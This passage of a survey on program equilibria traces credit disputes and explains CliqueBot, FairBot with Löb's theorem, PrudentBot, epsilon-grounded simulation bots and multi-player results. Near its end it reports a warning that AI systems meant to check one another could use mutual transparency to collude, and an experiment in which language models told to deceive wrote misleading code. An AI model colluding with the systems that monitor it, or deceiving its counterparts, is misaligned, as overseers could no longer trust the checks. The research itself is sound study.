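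Oesterheld gives McAfee and Howard priority for the cooperative result, but credits the concept of a program game to Rubinstein and Tennenholtz. Two papers he co-wrote list McAfee first among their sources for an idea. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) cites McAfee first among seven sources for the idea that mutual transparency allows cooperation in equilibrium, although its abstract names only Rubinstein and Tennenholtz. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) cites him first among four sources for games in which players submit programs. Both lists are in date order, so McAfee's position shows only that his paper is the oldest cited.

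The four papers since 2022 that credit McAfee are not independent of one another. Oesterheld wrote or co-wrote three of them. The fourth comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation in London, where Cooper was working when work on the simulation paper began.

Elsewhere the history starts later. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, describes the game as "first studied by Tennenholtz". Three recent papers do much the same:

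- Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, credit Rubinstein and Tennenholtz with the first formal account of such games.
- Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, credit Tennenholtz.
- Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also credit Tennenholtz, and write of "Tennenholtz's CliqueBot".

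None of the three papers cites McAfee or Howard. Duclaux and colleagues do cite Barasz and colleagues, who coined the name CliqueBot and credited the program to McAfee and Howard. Howard's paper appeared in a journal, so the omissions can't be explained entirely by how easy it is to overlook an unpublished typescript like McAfee's.

### Programs that differ only in a comment

Howard noticed that a few extra spaces make two versions of his program defect against each other. Later authors treat this as the program's main weakness. Critch points out that adding a comment, a note in the code that the computer ignores, has the same effect. Two programs that follow the same rule will also defect if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz and colleagues warn that a population of such programs would resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

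One could give the program a list of acceptable texts and have it cooperate with any opponent whose text is on it. Barasz and colleagues consider this only a partial remedy. Somebody must decide in advance which programs belong on the list, and the program still can't evaluate an opponent its author did not foresee. They wanted a program that could determine whether an unfamiliar opponent would cooperate.

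### Cooperation by proof

Their first solution is FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can express claims about programs because every program has a Gödel number.

If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so with Howard's payoffs no opponent can get more than 2 against FairBot. If two FairBots cooperate with each other, they are in equilibrium.

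It is not obvious that they do cooperate. Each seems to be waiting for the other, since neither will cooperate until it has proved that the other will. Critch reports that he put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □*P* for the statement that *P* has a proof in Peano arithmetic. Löb's theorem is:

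If Peano arithmetic proves □*P* → *P*, then it proves *P*.

The proof uses self-reference, much as quining does:

1. Construct a sentence *S* that is equivalent to "if *S* has a proof, then *P*".
2. Suppose that *S* has a proof. Then "if *S* has a proof, then *P*" has one too. So does "*S* has a proof", because Peano arithmetic can verify any actual proof. Together, these two give a proof of *P*.
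3. By assumption, *P* is true if it has a proof. So if *S* has a proof, then *P* is true. This is what *S* states, so the argument has now proved *S*.
4. Since *S* has a proof, *P* follows from step 3.

Peano arithmetic can carry out all of these steps itself, so it proves *P*.

Now let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so Peano arithmetic proves

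□*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*.

A proof of "*A* and *B*" would yield a proof of each part, and both programs would then cooperate. Peano arithmetic therefore proves

□(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).

By Löb's theorem, it also proves "*A* and *B*". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove this, in an unpublished draft.

The argument uses only the rule each program follows, not its text. Barasz and colleagues note that FairBots cooperate even when they are written in different programming languages and, under certain conditions, when they use different systems of axioms.

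### What proofs cost

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 instead of the 3 it could get by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot doesn't meet the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

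PrudentBot runs the second test with an extra axiom, which states that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but Peano arithmetic alone cannot prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that any statement has no proof would amount to proving the system consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot do for itself.

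A more basic difficulty is that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. FairBot as defined above is therefore not a program in the usual sense. A real program has to stop searching at some point, for instance after checking every proof of up to *k* characters. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and showed that two FairBots with this limit cooperate if *k* is large enough.

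Even a limited search is far too slow to run, because with an alphabet of 50 symbols, the number of texts exactly 100 characters long has 170 digits. Duclaux and colleagues proved theorems about how such programs play instead of running them, and checked the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

One of their results shows that the outcome depends heavily on what a program does when its proof search fails. The length-limited FairBot defects if it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate, while a program called CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots with a large enough length limit both defect, because each can prove, by the same use of Löb's theorem, that the other will. Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of how FairBot and CupodBot play against each other, proving that FairBot defects and CupodBot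 cooperates for any length limit they share.

The outcomes of some pairings are still unknown. For example, one program searches for a proof, of at most *k* symbols, that its opponent is CupodBot, and cooperates if it finds none. This program always cooperates with FairBot. But FairBot can establish this only by proving, also in at most *k* symbols, that the other program's search fails. Whether a proof that short exists depends on an open question in logic.

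Cooper and colleagues object on practical grounds that if the opponent is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output.

### Cooperation by simulation

Running an opponent's program is often easier than proving something about it, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed the ε-grounded Fair Bot, which avoids this endless loop. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that move.

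When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. The chain ends at each level with probability ε, so the chance of at least *n* nested simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, after an average of 1/ε program runs, or ten if ε = 0.1. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each of the others copies that move, so both players cooperate.

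Suppose that one player switches to a program that defects against the ε-grounded program with probability *p*. A simulated run receives the same input as a real one, so the new program can't behave well only when its opponent is simulating it. The ε-grounded program cooperates with probability

ε + (1 − ε)(1 − *p*) = 1 − (1 − ε)*p*.

With Howard's payoffs, a player gets 2 if the opponent cooperates, plus 1 for defecting. The deviator's average payoff is therefore

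2[1 − (1 − ε)*p*] + *p* = 2 − *p*(1 − 2ε).

If ε is at most 1/2, this is no more than 2, so two ε-grounded programs are in equilibrium. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. It rises to 2/3 in Oesterheld's table, which gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and a lone defector 4.

Because the ε-grounded program sometimes cooperates unconditionally, it gets 1 − ε on average against DefectBot, where a defector would get 1. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chain of simulations longer. Like FairBot, the program also cooperates with CooperateBot, forgoing the extra point it would get by defecting.

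The two repairs are compatible. Suppose FairBot plays against the ε-grounded program, and let *G* be the statement that the ε-grounded program cooperates. If *G* has a proof, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded program, whether or not it runs a simulation. Peano arithmetic therefore proves □*G* → *G*, and by Löb's theorem it proves *G*. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, so the ε-grounded program cooperates too.

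The ε-grounded program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot needs a small change to accept an opponent that defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε. With this change, any two of these programs cooperate and are in equilibrium. None of them cooperates with the self-recognising program, which still defects against any program whose text differs from its own.

### More than two players

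Oesterheld's program does not extend easily to three players. If each program simulates both of its opponents with probability 1 − ε, each simulation can start two more. Cooper and colleagues show that if ε is less than 1/2, the probability that the process ever ends is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is one in nine when ε = 0.1.

A program could instead pick one opponent at random and simulate only that one. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a program can punish everyone by defecting. But in some games a punishment has to target one particular player. If a simulation shows player 2 defecting, player 2 may have defected first or may be punishing player 3 for an earlier defection, and the program can't determine which.

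Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it moves at once. Otherwise, it simulates every program, including itself, on copies of the sequence with one or more numbers removed from the front. The simulated programs get lower counts, so the chain of simulations must end. The programs in effect play an imaginary repeated game in which each can detect who defected first. They can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach with coordinated random choices, provided that each player gets more than their minimax payoff. To finish in a reasonable time, the programs must store and reuse simulation results.

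Without shared random numbers, programs that simulate each other can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can. Cooper and colleagues prove this with a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector. Each pirate's minimax payoff is at most 9, so Tennenholtz's programs, which compare texts, can sustain 10 each.

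Programs that use their opponents' texts only to run them cannot do this. Each such program in effect has its own random time step, and can detect only defections that occur at earlier steps. Let *t* be the latest step that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose pirate 1 defects there. The other two can't deter this by defecting in return, because pirate 1 still gets 14 whenever it defects, and so at least 10.5 on average. Both of them have to hire lawyers instead.

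Let *a* be the probability that pirate 1 defects and *b* the probability that pirate 2 notices. An unpunished defection gains 4, and the lawyers cost pirate 1 only 1. Even if pirate 3 always notices, deterrence requires

4*a*(1 − *b*) ≤ *b*.

Since *a* is at least 3/4, *b* must be too, so pirate 2 must reach step *t* + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But then pirate 2 could defect on reaching step *t* + 1, and by the same reasoning pirate 1 would have to reach step *t* + 2 with probability at least 3/4. This contradicts the choice of *t* as the latest such step.

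### Partial and approximate reading

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* examines how much a program needs to know about its opponent. Each program sees only one number, a noisy measure of how much the two programs differ. In one example, each player chooses a threshold, and the player's program cooperates if the number it sees is at or below that threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

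If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. A player who lowers the threshold by a small amount *d* also increases the distance by *d*, and so defects with probability 2*d*. The opponent, whose threshold is still 1, defects with probability *d*. With Howard's payoffs, the player who lowered the threshold gains 2*d* from defecting and loses 2*d* from the opponent's defections, and so is no better off.

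Duclaux and colleagues studied a Prisoner's Dilemma among a fixed set of eight programs, varying how much a signal told each program about its opponent's identity. A program cooperated if it was sufficiently confident that it was facing an opponent it would cooperate with. When programs required 80% confidence and the signals reflected how opponents behave, full cooperation first became an equilibrium when the signal removed 48% of the uncertainty. In simulations, every population then evolved to full cooperation. Programs that required certainty needed full information. These figures assume that the undecided proof searches fail. If they succeed, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues warn that AI systems that are supposed to check one another could use such information to collude.

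Lin and colleagues propose having a language model infer what an opponent's program does, so that trivial differences in its text no longer matter. They tested the idea only in games where the players' interests coincide, so no player had a reason to exploit another.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well models from 2025 could predict a program's behavior. The models read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and judged whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time when the programs' class names, which could give away the strategy, were replaced, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was scrambled. This is good evidence that a model can predict what a program will do despite differences in wording, but a model that is sometimes wrong lacks FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

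The same authors also had models write programs to play against each other and revise them after seeing their opponents' previous code. Models told to deceive sometimes wrote code mainly to mislead, but they did not do much better than their opponents. Programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first set of games and much less afterwards. Each Prisoner's Dilemma lasted ten rounds, so programs similar to Tit for Tat could sustain cooperation without reading any code. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the one-shot game that McAfee and Howard considered.
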